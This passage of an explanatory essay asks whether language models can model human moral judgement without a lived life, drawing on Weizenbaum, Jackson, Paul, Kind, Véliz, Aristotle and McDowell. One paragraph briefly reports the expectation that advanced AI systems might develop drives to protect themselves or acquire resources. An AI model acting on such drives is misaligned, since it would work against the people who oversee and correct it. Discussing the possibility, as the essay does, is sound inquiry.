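# Can AI systems model human moral judgement without having lived a human life?

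## What does it mean for an AI system to model moral judgement?

Language models are AI systems that developers train to predict text and then adjust to answer questions and follow instructions. People increasingly ask them moral questions, such as whether to lend money to a relative who never pays it back, or whether to visit a dying parent after years of silence. The models answer readily, but philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether it matters that no model has ever owed money or lost a parent. Some hold that moral judgement draws on what a person has lived through, so a system without a human life will always lack part of it. Others reply that people have written so much about their lives that a system could learn what it needs from the record. A separate complaint, often confused with this dispute, is that models only reproduce the average opinion of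 the culture whose text they learned from.

### How developers make a language model

Language models are built with deep learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, contrasts this method with ordinary programming. Programmers write instructions, whereas a deep learning system learns patterns from examples. The model consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. When it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm changes those strengths slightly to make the same mistake less likely.

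In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Developers use text on the scale of the web, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that they struggle to curate so much of it. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). After "my brother got into grad school and asked me to help", a good model puts a high probability on "pay" and almost none on "giraffe". The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

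Suppose that six in ten comments on a certain kind of quarrel blame the person who wrote in, and four in ten do not. This penalty then averages about 0.67 (using natural logarithms) for a predictor that gives blame a probability of 0.6. It averages about 1.85 for one that gives blame a probability of 0.99, because that predictor is penalised heavily whenever a comment does not blame the writer. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the split rather than settling on the majority view.

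After pretraining, a language model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training trains it to answer. In the usual method, people compare two answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. A trade explainer, TDWI's *constitutional ai* (2026), describes a variant in which the model criticises and rewrites its own drafts against a list of written principles, and an AI system compares the answers in place of people. Post-training can also include explicitly moral material. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports training Claude on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. A model's verdict on a family quarrel therefore reflects both what people have written about such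 quarrels and what a company wanted its product to say about them.

The model has not lived through anything its training text describes. It has had no childhood and has no siblings. But the text contains many first-hand accounts by people who have, such as memoirs, letters and long posts about family fights. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* that models have trained extensively on Reddit, a discussion site with many such posts. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude "emerged primarily from a vast wealth of human experience", and immediately add that it is not a human.

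Some of that experience may reach a model even when nobody set out to report it. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of moral reasoning across languages, raises the possibility that a community's dealings with law and its enforcement leave traces in its language, and that these traces affect a model's answers to moral questions asked in that language. The study also finds that explicit cues about institutions can suppress the differences in answers between languages.

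The argument about moral judgement concerns human experience, which language models lack. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have any experience of their own, but even if they do, it is not the experience of living a human life.

### A brother, two children and a tuition bill

One everyday case from Russo and colleagues is enough to define the main terms. It comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who is in the wrong. The writer's brother got into graduate school and asked for help with the cost. The writer can afford to help but has two children, and asks whether it is acceptable to refuse.

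Russo and colleagues divide each stranger's answer into a verdict and a reason, and a full moral judgement has both. Among their sample answers, one finds the refusal acceptable because a parent owes more to children than to a brother. Another finds it wrong because family comes first and a chance like this comes once in a lifetime. A third also finds it wrong, but because helping the brother would set the children an example. Anyone who recorded only the verdicts would treat the last two answers as the same, although one is based on loyalty to the brother and the other on the children's upbringing.

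Most people would reconsider their verdict, and many would change it, if they learned that the money was all the writer had saved for a child's operation, or that the brother had paid for the writer's degree ten years ago. Nobody should change their verdict on learning that the brother asked on a Tuesday rather than a Monday. Context sensitivity means changing a judgement when, and only when, a morally relevant feature of the situation changes. The philosopher Joshua May gives a similar example in an interview with his university's news service, the UAB Reporter (2026): lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine as part of a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference to whether deceit is acceptable.

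The definition is incomplete because people do not always agree about which features are relevant. Someone who thinks of the money as a loan may care whether the brother wants to study medicine or medieval poetry, since one degree makes repayment more likely, while someone who thinks of it as a gift between siblings may find the question a little insulting. A researcher who tests a system for context sensitivity has therefore already taken a moral view, at least a modest one, about which details ought to count.

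### Predicting, having the right reasons, understanding

To "model" moral judgement can mean only to predict it, as a weather model predicts rain. Suppose 100 people read about the brother and 70 find the refusal acceptable. A system that outputs "acceptable" has predicted the majority verdict, and one that outputs "about 70 per cent" has done better, because it has also captured how opinion divided. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early systematic work on morality in language models took this approach, asking whether models could reproduce people's judgements. A model succeeds in this sense if its answers match people's answers. As Nautilus remarked of Delphi, an early system built on the judgements of American crowd workers, "accuracy" here means re-creating human morality, which is different from being correct about right and wrong.

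A system can predict moral judgements well for bad reasons. Suppose it has learned from forum posts that readers tend to side with writers who mention children, and so gives the popular verdict on the tuition bill. If the two children were instead surgeons in their late thirties, most people would no longer see what a parent owes to children as a reason for keeping this money back. A system that relies only on the word "kids" would still side with the writer. It matched the majority's verdict on the original case without taking anyone's needs into account, and no score on that case could have shown this.

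May and his co-authors, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever means, while moral competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. May told the UAB Reporter that "you can perform well but not understand."

Understanding arguably requires more than competence, because a system must also grasp why an act is right or wrong well enough to explain the reason and apply it to new cases. A system could respond correctly to the children's ages, health and income, yet fail to see that the same consideration, that somebody already depends on the money, applies to a woman who looks after a disabled father and whose sister wants money to open a shop. An explanation alone would not show understanding, since a language model can produce a fluent rationale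 for almost any verdict, and that rationale may itself be a prediction of what rationales usually look like. The boundary between competence and understanding is also less clear than the boundary between prediction and either of them, because a system that responded to the right considerations in enough new cases would already be doing much of what people mean by understanding.

A person can also understand a moral case well and still be bad at predicting how others will judge it. An aunt with careful but unpopular views about money in families may understand the brother's case better than anyone on the forum, yet be very bad at guessing how the forum will vote.

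*Discerning What Matters* (2025) supports the distinction with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes numbers bigger, and nobody would call it competent at mathematics. It is controversial whether morality, like arithmetic, has correct answers whatever people think, but the distinction does not require that it does. People who think morality is a human creation still distinguish between a man who keeps his money for his children's sake and one who keeps it to spite his brother and then gives his children as the reason.

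A better objection is that prediction and competence may converge as the cases multiply. A system that predicted people's verdicts in every variation, including those with surgeons, could not be relying on the word "kids", and at some point the simplest way to predict what people say is to track what they care about. Accurate prediction over many varied cases therefore seems to be some evidence of competence, though a perfect predictor would still reproduce people's prejudices along with their good sense.

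### Weizenbaum's worry

People doubted that machines could deal with human problems long before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of a user's sentence and using them in questions. The program was very simple, but users confided in it. Their reaction eventually made him a critic of artificial intelligence, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he wrote that no computer could "confront genuine human problems in human terms".

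Weizenbaum (1976) replied to a hostile review by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in *A Response to John McCarthy*. He pointed out that his book set no bound on how intelligent a computer might become. He used the term socialization for how a being acquires knowledge from its experience of the world, and argued that a computer's socialization must differ from a person's. Its intelligence will therefore remain alien to human intelligence over "a certain range of human affairs".

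McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, offered a counterexample: people who are both deaf and blind develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's, although they miss much of what others learn from. The example shows that a mind can make up for large gaps in experience, but it may not answer Weizenbaum, since a deaf-blind child still gets hungry, has a family and can lose someone. Language models have made the exchange harder to judge than it was in 1976. Weizenbaum was writing long before any machine learned from large amounts of human writing, and a model that learns about people entirely from what they wrote is closer to human affairs, or at least to reports of them, than anything he had in view.

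Weizenbaum also objected to computers making judicial and psychiatric decisions, even correct ones. In a passage that *The Limits of Computation* quotes from the book, he allows that computers may sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Besides this objection to their reasons, he insists that computers ought not to have such tasks at all. That second objection is about standing, meaning whether someone is in a position to judge or advise another person. A system could have excellent reasons and still lack standing, much as a stranger on a train might be right about someone's marriage without being in a position to advise them.

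### Two claims that stand or fall separately

Weizenbaum's argument is a precursor of the claim that a system without a human life must miss something in moral judgement. The weak version, that a judge must have lived through the situation she is judging, is easy to refute, because nobody has lived through everything and a childless judge can decide a custody case well. The strong version is that she must have lived some human life. The childless judge was once a child, has depended on other people, and has badly wanted something and not got it. She can draw on those experiences to understand what a parent fears. A language model has only other people's descriptions to start from. If those descriptions leave out part of what makes a refusal hurt the brother, or convey it only in words that mean little to someone who has never felt hurt, more text will not supply it.

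The word "must" extends this claim to every such system, however capable, so a list of mistakes by current models would not establish it. The claim also leaves open where the loss would appear. A model might match people's verdicts on the tuition bill exactly and fall short only in understanding why the brother's request matters at all.

The other claim is that a model substitutes a cultural average for what it lacks. The best case for this starts with training, since text prediction favours whatever is common in the text and post-training favours whatever most raters will approve of. A model also has no stake in the dispute and no personal history that might pull it away from the middle. On this account, users mistake a fluent statement of some population's average opinion for moral insight, and minority views drop out however good the arguments for them are.

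An "average" judgement can mean the majority verdict or the mean. If 60 people in 100 blame the writer, a model that always answers "wrong" gives the majority verdict, and a model that rates the refusal as mildly wrong gives something like the mean. A model that answers "wrong" in 60 runs out of 100 reproduces the disagreement instead. An ideal text predictor would also reproduce the disagreement, so prediction alone does not explain a pull towards the average. Post-training might explain it, or always picking the most likely answer. Russo and colleagues tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and o1, and found a systematic tendency to approximate majority opinion.

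Neither claim implies the other. Developers could train a model on the writings of one severe religious sect, and its verdicts would be far from the wider society's average, but it would have lived no more of a human life than any other model. Conversely, many people who have lived long, eventful lives hold conventional opinions. Developers can also choose to aim for the average. Anthropic observed in a 2024 post, quoted by Willison (2024), that training a model to adopt "middle" views still trains it to accept a single moral view of the world.

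An experiment by Russo and colleagues supports the same point. They gave models profiles of the values that people invoke on a given topic and asked for verdicts in light of those profiles. The average gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that found the conduct acceptable fell from 22 percentage points to 8. A model can therefore move away from a single dominant verdict and towards the real spread of opinion without having lived a human life, although one could say that the models borrowed some experience, since the profiles came from reasons that people had written.

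Even if models have no lives of their own to judge from and fall back on the average judgement, it doesn't follow that the first causes the second. Showing that would take evidence that models favour the average because they haven't lived a life, and not because of how companies train them.

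## Why might moral judgement require lived experience?

Anyone who thinks that language models make poor moral judgements because they have not lived must explain what living adds to a person's judgement. Philosophers have offered three main explanations: living teaches people what experiences are like, it makes things matter to them, and it trains them to see what a particular situation requires. Each explanation leads to an argument that models lack something people have, but the arguments differ about what that is.

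### Knowing what an experience is like

Suppose a man promised to give a speech at his sister's wedding, and his daughter died two months before the day. May he stay at home? The answer depends on how much his grief counts against the promise, and one might doubt that anybody could tell who had no idea what such grief is like. Set out in steps, the doubt becomes this argument:

1. Nobody can know what certain experiences are like without having had them, or others close to them.
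2. Anyone who does not know what an experience is like cannot weigh it rightly in a moral judgement.
3. A language model has not had the experiences that human moral problems involve, or any close to them.
4. So a language model cannot weigh those experiences rightly.

The best-known support for the first premise is a thought experiment that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes at length. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned all the physical information about colour vision, including which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina and how this leads people to say that the sky is blue. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something, and concluded that there is more to know about experience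 than physical information. In a survey that the encyclopedia cites, 82 per cent of respondents agreed that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red.

Jackson gave up his conclusion in *Postscript on Qualia*, and now thinks that someone who knew enough about the physical nature of our world could in principle deduce what red is like. This doesn't help the case for language models much, since text from the web is nowhere near a complete physical account of the world. Most philosophers who reject Jackson's conclusion also still agree that Mary does not know what red is like until she sees it. David Lewis, for example, held that seeing red teaches her no new fact, but gives her the abilities to recognise, imagine and remember it. If Lewis is right, a model would lack an ability that grieving people have even if its training text contained every fact about grief.

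Mary learned from science textbooks, however, whereas a language model has read a vast number of first-hand accounts. Work by the Yale philosopher L. A. Paul suggests that such accounts would not have been enough for Mary. In her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), Paul imagines that Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. Friends who have already accepted tell you that you will love it, but that you have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she most cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. She argues that descriptions of such experiences are not enough because they work only for people who have already had the right sort of experience. Being told that a dress is slightly greener than the sky helps a sighted person imagine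 it, but not somebody who has never seen colour. If Paul is right, a language model is in a worse position than any human reader, because it has no experience of human life with which to understand the descriptions.

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that a person who decides whether to have a child based on what she expects it to be like for her does not choose rationally, whichever way she decides. This conclusion is about choosing for oneself. Extending it to moral judgements about other people requires the second premise, that whoever does not know what an experience is like cannot weigh it rightly.

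Moral judgement might require lived experience because how much a harm counts depends on how bad it is for the person who suffers it, and this depends partly on how it feels. Someone who thinks of grief as a long bad mood might tell a bereaved father to cheer up and go to a wedding. *Feeling pain for the very first time* (Kahane, 2010) makes a related claim, that a person who feels pain for the first time gains new knowledge about what there is reason to do. Fiona Woollard, a philosopher at the University of Southampton, had long been interested in the ethics of abortion when she became pregnant. According to the Templeton Foundation's *pregnant pause*, she then found most of the philosophical literature dissatisfying because it gave no accurate sense of what being pregnant is like as a whole. She also found her new understanding hard to explain to people who had never been pregnant, which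 suggests that better descriptions would only partly solve the problem.

The premise is still too strong, because a judge can weigh some experiences she has never had. People who have had both a broken leg and a kidney stone can report which was worse, and someone who has had neither can use their reports to decide which patient to treat first. With enough such comparisons, a judge could arrive at roughly the right weights for experiences she knows only from other people's reports. She might not see why the weights are what they are, and she might misjudge a harm that nobody had compared with anything.

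Amy Kind, a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, disputes the first premise instead. In *What Imagination Teaches* (2018), she argues that people can work out what many new experiences are like through "imaginative scaffolding", which means starting from experiences they have had and adding, subtracting and modifying. A hiker who has walked other desert trails can work out what a new one will be like. Similarly, someone who has loved her parents, her friends and a Labrador has experiences to draw on in imagining a parent's love. Kind thinks most people who fail at this have hardly tried, and she includes herself before she had children. A few people in her audiences told her that they had tried seriously and got it about right, though new parents may not remember exactly what they had imagined.

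Kind also points out that imagining is a skill and some people are extraordinarily good at it. The animal scientist Temple Grandin tested cattle-handling equipment in her imagination, with different breeds and in different weather, and the equipment worked as she had predicted. But this shows that Grandin could predict what cattle would do, which may not require knowing how they feel.

Other philosophers think that comparison with similar experiences is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports Harman's suggestion that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like, and Krishnamurthy says the same of babysitting or raising a cat. Paul replied to Harman that someone with experience so close to parenthood may already have gone through the change. Arpaly blames "crappy" imaginations for people's failure to foresee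 what something will be like. Certain details have not occurred to them, or they trust their own imagination more than what others tell them, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative. Arpaly's diagnosis is the most encouraging for language models, since a large collection of first-hand accounts can supply the overlooked details.

Kind's reply is much weaker for a language model than for a person. Scaffolding works by adding to or subtracting from one's own past experience. The childless judge has plenty of experience to start from, but a language model has nothing to work with if it has no experiences at all. Kind concedes that Mary, and people who gain a wholly new sense, may be exceptions to her view. She does not find the exception very interesting, because few of the big decisions in life are like Mary's, but it is the most important case for language models.

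Kind (2021), in *Bridging the Divide*, extends her optimism to people whose lives differ greatly in race, gender or trauma. She recommends that people listen to one another as well as imagine, and points out that understanding, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees. Both points help a defender of language models, because training on the writing of a great many people is in effect a way of listening to them, and a model might understand grief a little without understanding it fully. Kind is answering an argument that goes back to Thomas Nagel, who held that human beings cannot imagine what it is like to be a bat because their own experience gives them too little to start from. A language model may be about as far from us as we are from bats, but it has the advantage of being trained on people's memoirs, and we have no similar accounts from bats.

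This argument is therefore only a weak objection to the idea that a model can predict moral judgements. People reveal how much weight they give to grief when they excuse somebody for it, and a system can learn those weights from their verdicts. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that a model can have moral understanding. A model that excuses the father because bereaved people are usually excused does not understand what makes his absence forgivable, and it could misjudge a case involving a new kind of loss.

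### Feeling and moral zombies

According to sentimentalism, moral judgement rests on feeling. Its best-known defender is the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. A woman may believe that a child is drowning and that she could pull him out, but on Hume's view she will not try to save him unless she also feels something about it.

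Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, takes up Hume's view and applies it to machines. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, is mainly asking whether algorithms can be moral agents, meaning beings that can answer for what they do. Her argument also applies to moral judgement:

1. A being judges for moral reasons only if those reasons matter to it.
2. Nothing matters to a being that can feel neither pleasure nor pain.
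3. A language model can feel neither.
4. So a language model does not judge for moral reasons.

A zombie, in the philosophy of mind, is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity and protect the vulnerable, and also insult and betray people, as we do. But they never feel guilt or sympathy. Suppose a woman asks one to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie stops, but Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to the woman's reason. At most, its values would be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. Véliz thinks present-day algorithms resemble these zombies in the tasks they perform, such as choosing among job candidates, though not in their overall behaviour.

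Véliz argues that moral agents need a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, because they imagine how their actions would affect others and feel distressed or glad at the thought. They do not need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, although people who have been through something similar often give special comfort. An AI system that could suffer would therefore meet this requirement without having lived a human life, though Véliz adds that moral agency may take more than feeling.

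Rationalists hold that reason can establish what is right without feeling. On Immanuel Kant's view, someone who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep is acting on a policy that would defeat itself if everybody followed it, because nobody would lend on such promises. Someone judging the borrower can see this without feeling anything about the lender. The philosophers Groff and Symons observe in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that each moral theory requires different capacities of a moral agent. A follower of Hume must reliably feel certain sentiments, a Kantian must be able to reason about what to do and act on it, and a utilitarian must be able to calculate amounts and kinds of pleasure, and "perhaps" to experience them too.

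The rationalist reply is strong for debts and promises but weaker for cruelty. It is hard to explain why burning somebody's hand for fun is wrong without mentioning that it hurts, and a judge who had never been hurt would have to take that on trust. Rationalism also doesn't automatically imply that language models can make moral judgements. Kant's moral agent recognises what morality demands and holds herself to it, and a system trained to predict text and then to produce answers that raters prefer might not do this.

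Another reply to Hume is that his point concerns motivation, and someone judging other people's quarrels does not have to act. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to ring her mother yet feel no pull to do it. If she can judge without being moved, perhaps a machine can too. A sentimentalist could answer that she has felt the pull before and remembers it, whereas the machine has never felt it.

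Véliz considers several objections to her argument, including that nobody can prove algorithms feel nothing. She agrees, but says nobody can prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient. She also suspects that a machine would need a body much like ours to feel anything.

A functionalist might object that being a moral agent is nothing more than acting like one. Véliz first answers that machines may never manage to act like moral agents, because programmers can only give them stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, a programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, but this rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. Adding an exception for vaccinations fixes that case but not others that nobody has foreseen. The example fits hand-written instructions better than language models, which don't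 depend on a programmer to list the exceptions. But a model can still pick up a bad stand-in for a moral reason, such as the word "kids".

Véliz's 2021 claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it differently, fits language models poorly. Anyone can now type an objection to a language model's verdict and see the verdict change. Véliz could reply that the model is reacting to words that look like a reason and does not care about what the reason describes. That may be so, but then her argument depends entirely on whether the model cares, and the visible difference between persuading and programming no longer supports it.

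The answer she considers more important is that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the companies that design and use them escape blame for the harm they cause. A hospital should certainly not be able to shift moral blame for a wrongful death onto its software. But this is a reason to hold people responsible, and it doesn't show whether the software understands pain.

Véliz answers two more objections. The first is that some AI researchers expect advanced systems to develop drives, for example to protect themselves or acquire resources, and moral motivation might seem only a short step further. She replies that "drive" is a figure of speech here, since a machine can pursue a goal without finding it worthwhile. The second is that algorithms are not intelligent enough yet. She replies that a chess program morally opposed to chess could at least switch itself off in protest, and that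 almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. She also cites psychopaths, who are often intelligent and can report what others think is wrong but, she argues, do not appreciate moral reasons.

If Véliz is right, a language model lacks both moral competence and moral understanding, because no moral reason matters to it. Her concern with blame also bears on whether a model has the standing to give moral advice, since people may reasonably want advice from someone who can be held responsible for it. Her argument gives no reason to doubt that a model can predict people's moral judgements, because moral zombies, by definition, say and do exactly what people would.

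### Practical wisdom

Aristotle's account of moral judgement starts with particular situations. He called the ability to see what to do in one of them *phronesis*, which translators usually render as practical wisdom. People are not born with it and cannot get it from a book of rules. They develop it by making decisions, seeing how these turn out and living with the results. A woman who once told a friend a hard truth at the wrong moment, and lost the friend for two years, has learned something about honesty that she could not easily put into a rule. One can turn this into an argument about machines:

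1. In hard cases, judging well means seeing what matters most in this situation, and no rule or generalisation from earlier cases settles that.
2. People acquire this ability by making decisions and living with the results.
3. A language model generalises from text and does not live with the results of anything.
4. So a language model will not reliably judge hard cases well.

Groff and Symons give the most detailed defence of the first premise. They start from Aristotle's distinction between natural virtue, which consists of good habits and good intentions, and full virtue, which adds practical wisdom. Nice teenagers have only natural virtue. They want to do right but cannot yet tell, in every situation, what that would be. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a system could reach this level, which they call "nice teenager level morality", if it learned from enough praiseworthy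 decisions. But they argue that machine learning will never get beyond it.

Their reason is that values conflict, and a system needs some way to decide which comes first. They mention Sparrow, an experimental DeepMind chatbot that was trained to follow 19 rules, such as not pretending to have a body, but could not settle conflicts between them. Similarly, one set of training examples might teach respect for individual patients and another might teach fairness across a population, but a hospital short of resources must sometimes choose between the two. A third set could teach the system when to prefer each, but Groff and Symons ask whether that trained capacity would need a ranking of its own.

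Groff and Symons give the example of a man who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while the colleague is at a conference. He then gets the chance to hear Primus, a rock band he has wanted to see live all his life, but the concert is far away and he would have to stay overnight. Some mature adults would forgive him for going, but a certain kind of teenager would insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect a machine to be equally unable to judge how much the promise matters here. They also expect it to share other adolescent faults, such as black-and-white thinking and conformism. They attribute the conformism to machine learning fitting its outputs to what is probable in the training data, not to the lack of a life.

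The worry about ranking depends on the assumption that developers teach values one at a time and then need something else to rank them. But people's accounts of real decisions usually involve several values at once and include somebody's view of how they balanced. A system that learns from whole cases could learn the balance along with the values, which is presumably how teenagers learn much of it. A sceptic could also ask what ranks a wise person's values. For Groff and Symons, the answer is practical wisdom itself, which they take to be a power that nobody can reduce to regular patterns. That is Aristotle's view, but someone who thinks a machine could learn to judge wisely will not accept it as a premise. Groff and Symons acknowledge that Kantians and utilitarians will find little of their argument conclusive.

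Their argument also has little to do with living with the results of one's decisions. It would rule out even a robot that had spent forty years in a family, made mistakes and seen what came of them, if it had learned by ordinary machine learning. The claim that a judge needs a life of her own therefore depends on the second premise, which needs separate support.

### Could other people's cases replace one's own?

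People often learn from other people's decisions, which challenges the second premise. Medical students read case histories, and nobody expects surgeons to learn only from their own mistakes. Kind quotes Barack Obama, who said that reading fiction throughout his presidency had helped him imagine what was going on in people's lives. One person makes a limited number of serious moral decisions, most of them among similar people. A language model has read about millions, including many that went badly for reasons the people involved saw only afterwards. If experience matters because it provides examples, the model has far more of it than Aristotle's wise man.

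But reading about a case gives little practice at noticing what matters, which Aristotle's followers consider a large part of practical wisdom, because the writer has already decided what to mention. The writer who asked about the tuition bill mentioned the two children and said there was enough money. Someone facing that decision in life would have had to notice for herself that the children mattered, and perhaps also that her brother had stopped ringing at weekends.

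People and language models also differ in the feedback they get. People who live with a decision find out whether it was a good one, sometimes years later and often through regret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cashman and Cushman's suggestion that moral failure can teach valuable lessons and change how people act for the better. The raters who compare a model's answers in post-training can tell whether the advice sounds wise, but they can't know whether the brothers were still speaking to each other the following Christmas. In principle, developers could collect such outcomes and train on them, and a model would then learn from results without suffering them. Whether suffering adds anything beyond the information is the question Véliz's argument raises.

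Sarah Moss raises a problem with testimony that seems to weaken the case for relying on any large record of it. Suppose half of the people who go through childbirth report that it was miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A pregnant woman who may decline one can't conclude from the first figure that she has an even chance of finding childbirth miraculous. She would first have to know which group she belongs to, and with life-changing experiences the relevant groups may not be obvious. The same problem arises when a model judges the tuition case from thousands of similar quarrels, since this family may differ from most of the others in a way that nobody has recorded.

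The difficulty is at least as bad for a person who relies on her own life, because she has a sample of one. A man whose brother never repaid a loan, for example, may judge other people's brothers poorly. Imagination does not always correct for this. *Social-epistemic practice and the limits of imagination* (2022) points out that common ideas about disability often contradict what disabled people report, and suggests that people carry their biases with them when they imagine other lives. A large record can therefore replace much of what experience teaches, and for some purposes it is better, but it is a poorer substitute when the skill is noticing what nobody has pointed out.

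### Which arguments predict mistakes?

In 1958 the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who studies human beings without sharing their feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Martian can predict everything people do and say, including their laughter at jokes and their solemn behaviour at an armistice commemoration. But it has no compassion or piety of its own, so it lacks the kind of empathy that depends on having felt such things. If Feigl's Martian is possible, predicting people's moral judgements perfectly would not show that the predictor understood what those judgements were about.

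A language model could give the right verdict in every case without refuting Véliz's argument. It would be in the position of a moral zombie, and she would still deny that it judged for moral reasons. Her remarks about stand-ins do imply that the model would make mistakes in situations unlike any it has met before. But she could withdraw that prediction and keep her main conclusion, so an experiment that found no such mistakes would not undermine that conclusion. Refuting it would require showing that a judge can respond to moral reasons without feeling anything, or that the model does feel something.

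The argument from Mary and Paul claims both that a model cannot weigh experiences such as grief or pregnancy rightly and that it does not know what they are like. If the first claim is true, the model should sometimes misjudge cases in which these experiences are decisive. Its mistakes should be worst for experiences that people find hard to describe and have seldom compared with others. If researchers tested such cases and found no more mistakes than well-informed people make, that would be evidence against the first claim. It would not be evidence against the second, so one could still suspect that the model does not fully understand why the father may stay at home.

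Good results from AI systems would weaken the argument from practical wisdom more than the other arguments. Groff and Symons predict that models will judge rigidly, defer too much to the crowd, and choose arbitrarily when values conflict. Researchers can test for all of these failures without settling what the model feels. If a model handled the geranium and hospital cases and a long run of unfamiliar conflicts as well as a wise adult would, Groff and Symons could still say that it lacked practical wisdom because it reached its judgements by generalising from examples. But they would then be relying on their definition of practical wisdom, and the model's judgements would no longer support their view.

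## Is there a pattern in moral judgements that an outsider could learn?

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell gave a reason to doubt that a creature like Feigl's Martian could predict people's moral talk without sharing their feelings. He argued that someone who observed a community's moral talk only from the outside might never learn how its moral words apply to new cases. If he was right, a language model that only picks up regularities in people's verdicts should make mistakes about unfamiliar situations, and a researcher could catch them by comparing its answers with people's.

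### What do cruel acts have in common?

McDowell's argument is about words such as "cruel", "kind" and "courageous". Philosophers now call the concepts behind them thick, because they both describe and evaluate. Someone who hears that a man did something cruel, for example, can guess that somebody suffered. "Wrong" is a thin concept, so someone who hears only that he did something wrong learns almost nothing about what he did.

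It is hard to describe which acts are cruel without using the word "cruel" or one like it. Causing pain is not enough to make an act cruel. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples by Margaret Little: it can be cruel to kick a dog, to tease somebody who is easily hurt, or to forget a friend when sending out party invitations, but a doctor who performs a spinal tap also causes pain and is not cruel. If we exclude pain meant for the sufferer's own good, we excuse the doctor, but also a father who mocks his son's stammer every evening to toughen him up. Nor can we require that the person wants to cause pain, because whoever forgot the invitation didn't do it on purpose. A woman who leaves her boyfriend may cause him more pain than any of these people, and most of us would call her cruel only if she did it in a certain way, for instance by text message on the morning of his mother's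 funeral.

Someone who understands cruelty can sort these cases easily. If asked how, she might say that a cruel person does not care enough about the pain. But "enough" means as much as he should, so her definition already contains a moral judgement.

Kindness is no easier to define. In an example by Simon Kirchin that Väyrynen also quotes, not sharing chocolate with a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but if the chocolate could rot her teeth, not sharing it might be kind. If somebody has just hurt her feelings, sharing it might be kinder after all. Kirchin thinks such variations can go on indefinitely.

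McDowell argued that there may be no neutral description that fits all cruel acts and only cruel acts. If so, an outsider who studied a list of cruel acts described in neutral terms, however long, would have no basis for deciding whether a new act belonged on it.

### Who counts as an outsider?

*Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) quotes in full a passage in which McDowell sees no difficulty in predicting how a community uses a word without sharing the admiration it expresses. For example, an atheist anthropologist can learn what a village counts as sacrilege by working out what the villagers hold sacred and why. McDowell doubts that an observer could predict this by only recording which acts the villagers call by which name, without trying to make sense of their concerns. This is easily misread as the stronger claim that only someone who shares a community's values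 can predict how it uses its moral words.

He imagined this observer to attack non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes such as approval instead of stating facts. On R. M. Hare's version, calling an act cruel describes it in neutral terms and adds disapproval. If Hare is right, someone with no interest in the disapproval should still be able to learn the description.

Hare replied that a hard-bitten man who does not value kindness can still recognise the qualities that people call kind, and can predict that they will call somebody else kind if she has very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes what McDowell denies, that kind people resemble one another in some way the hard-bitten man can describe neutrally. But Blomberg also finds McDowell's argument "remarkably weak", partly because it depends on a disputed intuition about an imaginary observer.

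Bernard Williams took a position between Hare's and the more extreme one held by McDowell's readers. He thought an insightful observer could anticipate how people would use a word like "kind" without sharing their values, but only by grasping in imagination what the word is for. Blomberg complains that nobody has explained how grasping the point of a value in imagination differs from accepting the value.

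A language model is not clearly an outsider in McDowell's sense. In its training text, people explain why a remark was cruel, deny that it was, apologise for it and bring it up again years later, which is much more than a list of acts labelled "cruel" or "not cruel". Training on this text may amount to making sense of people's concerns, or it may only give the model more regularities to work with. McDowell's argument applies to the model only in the second case.

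### Features that change sides

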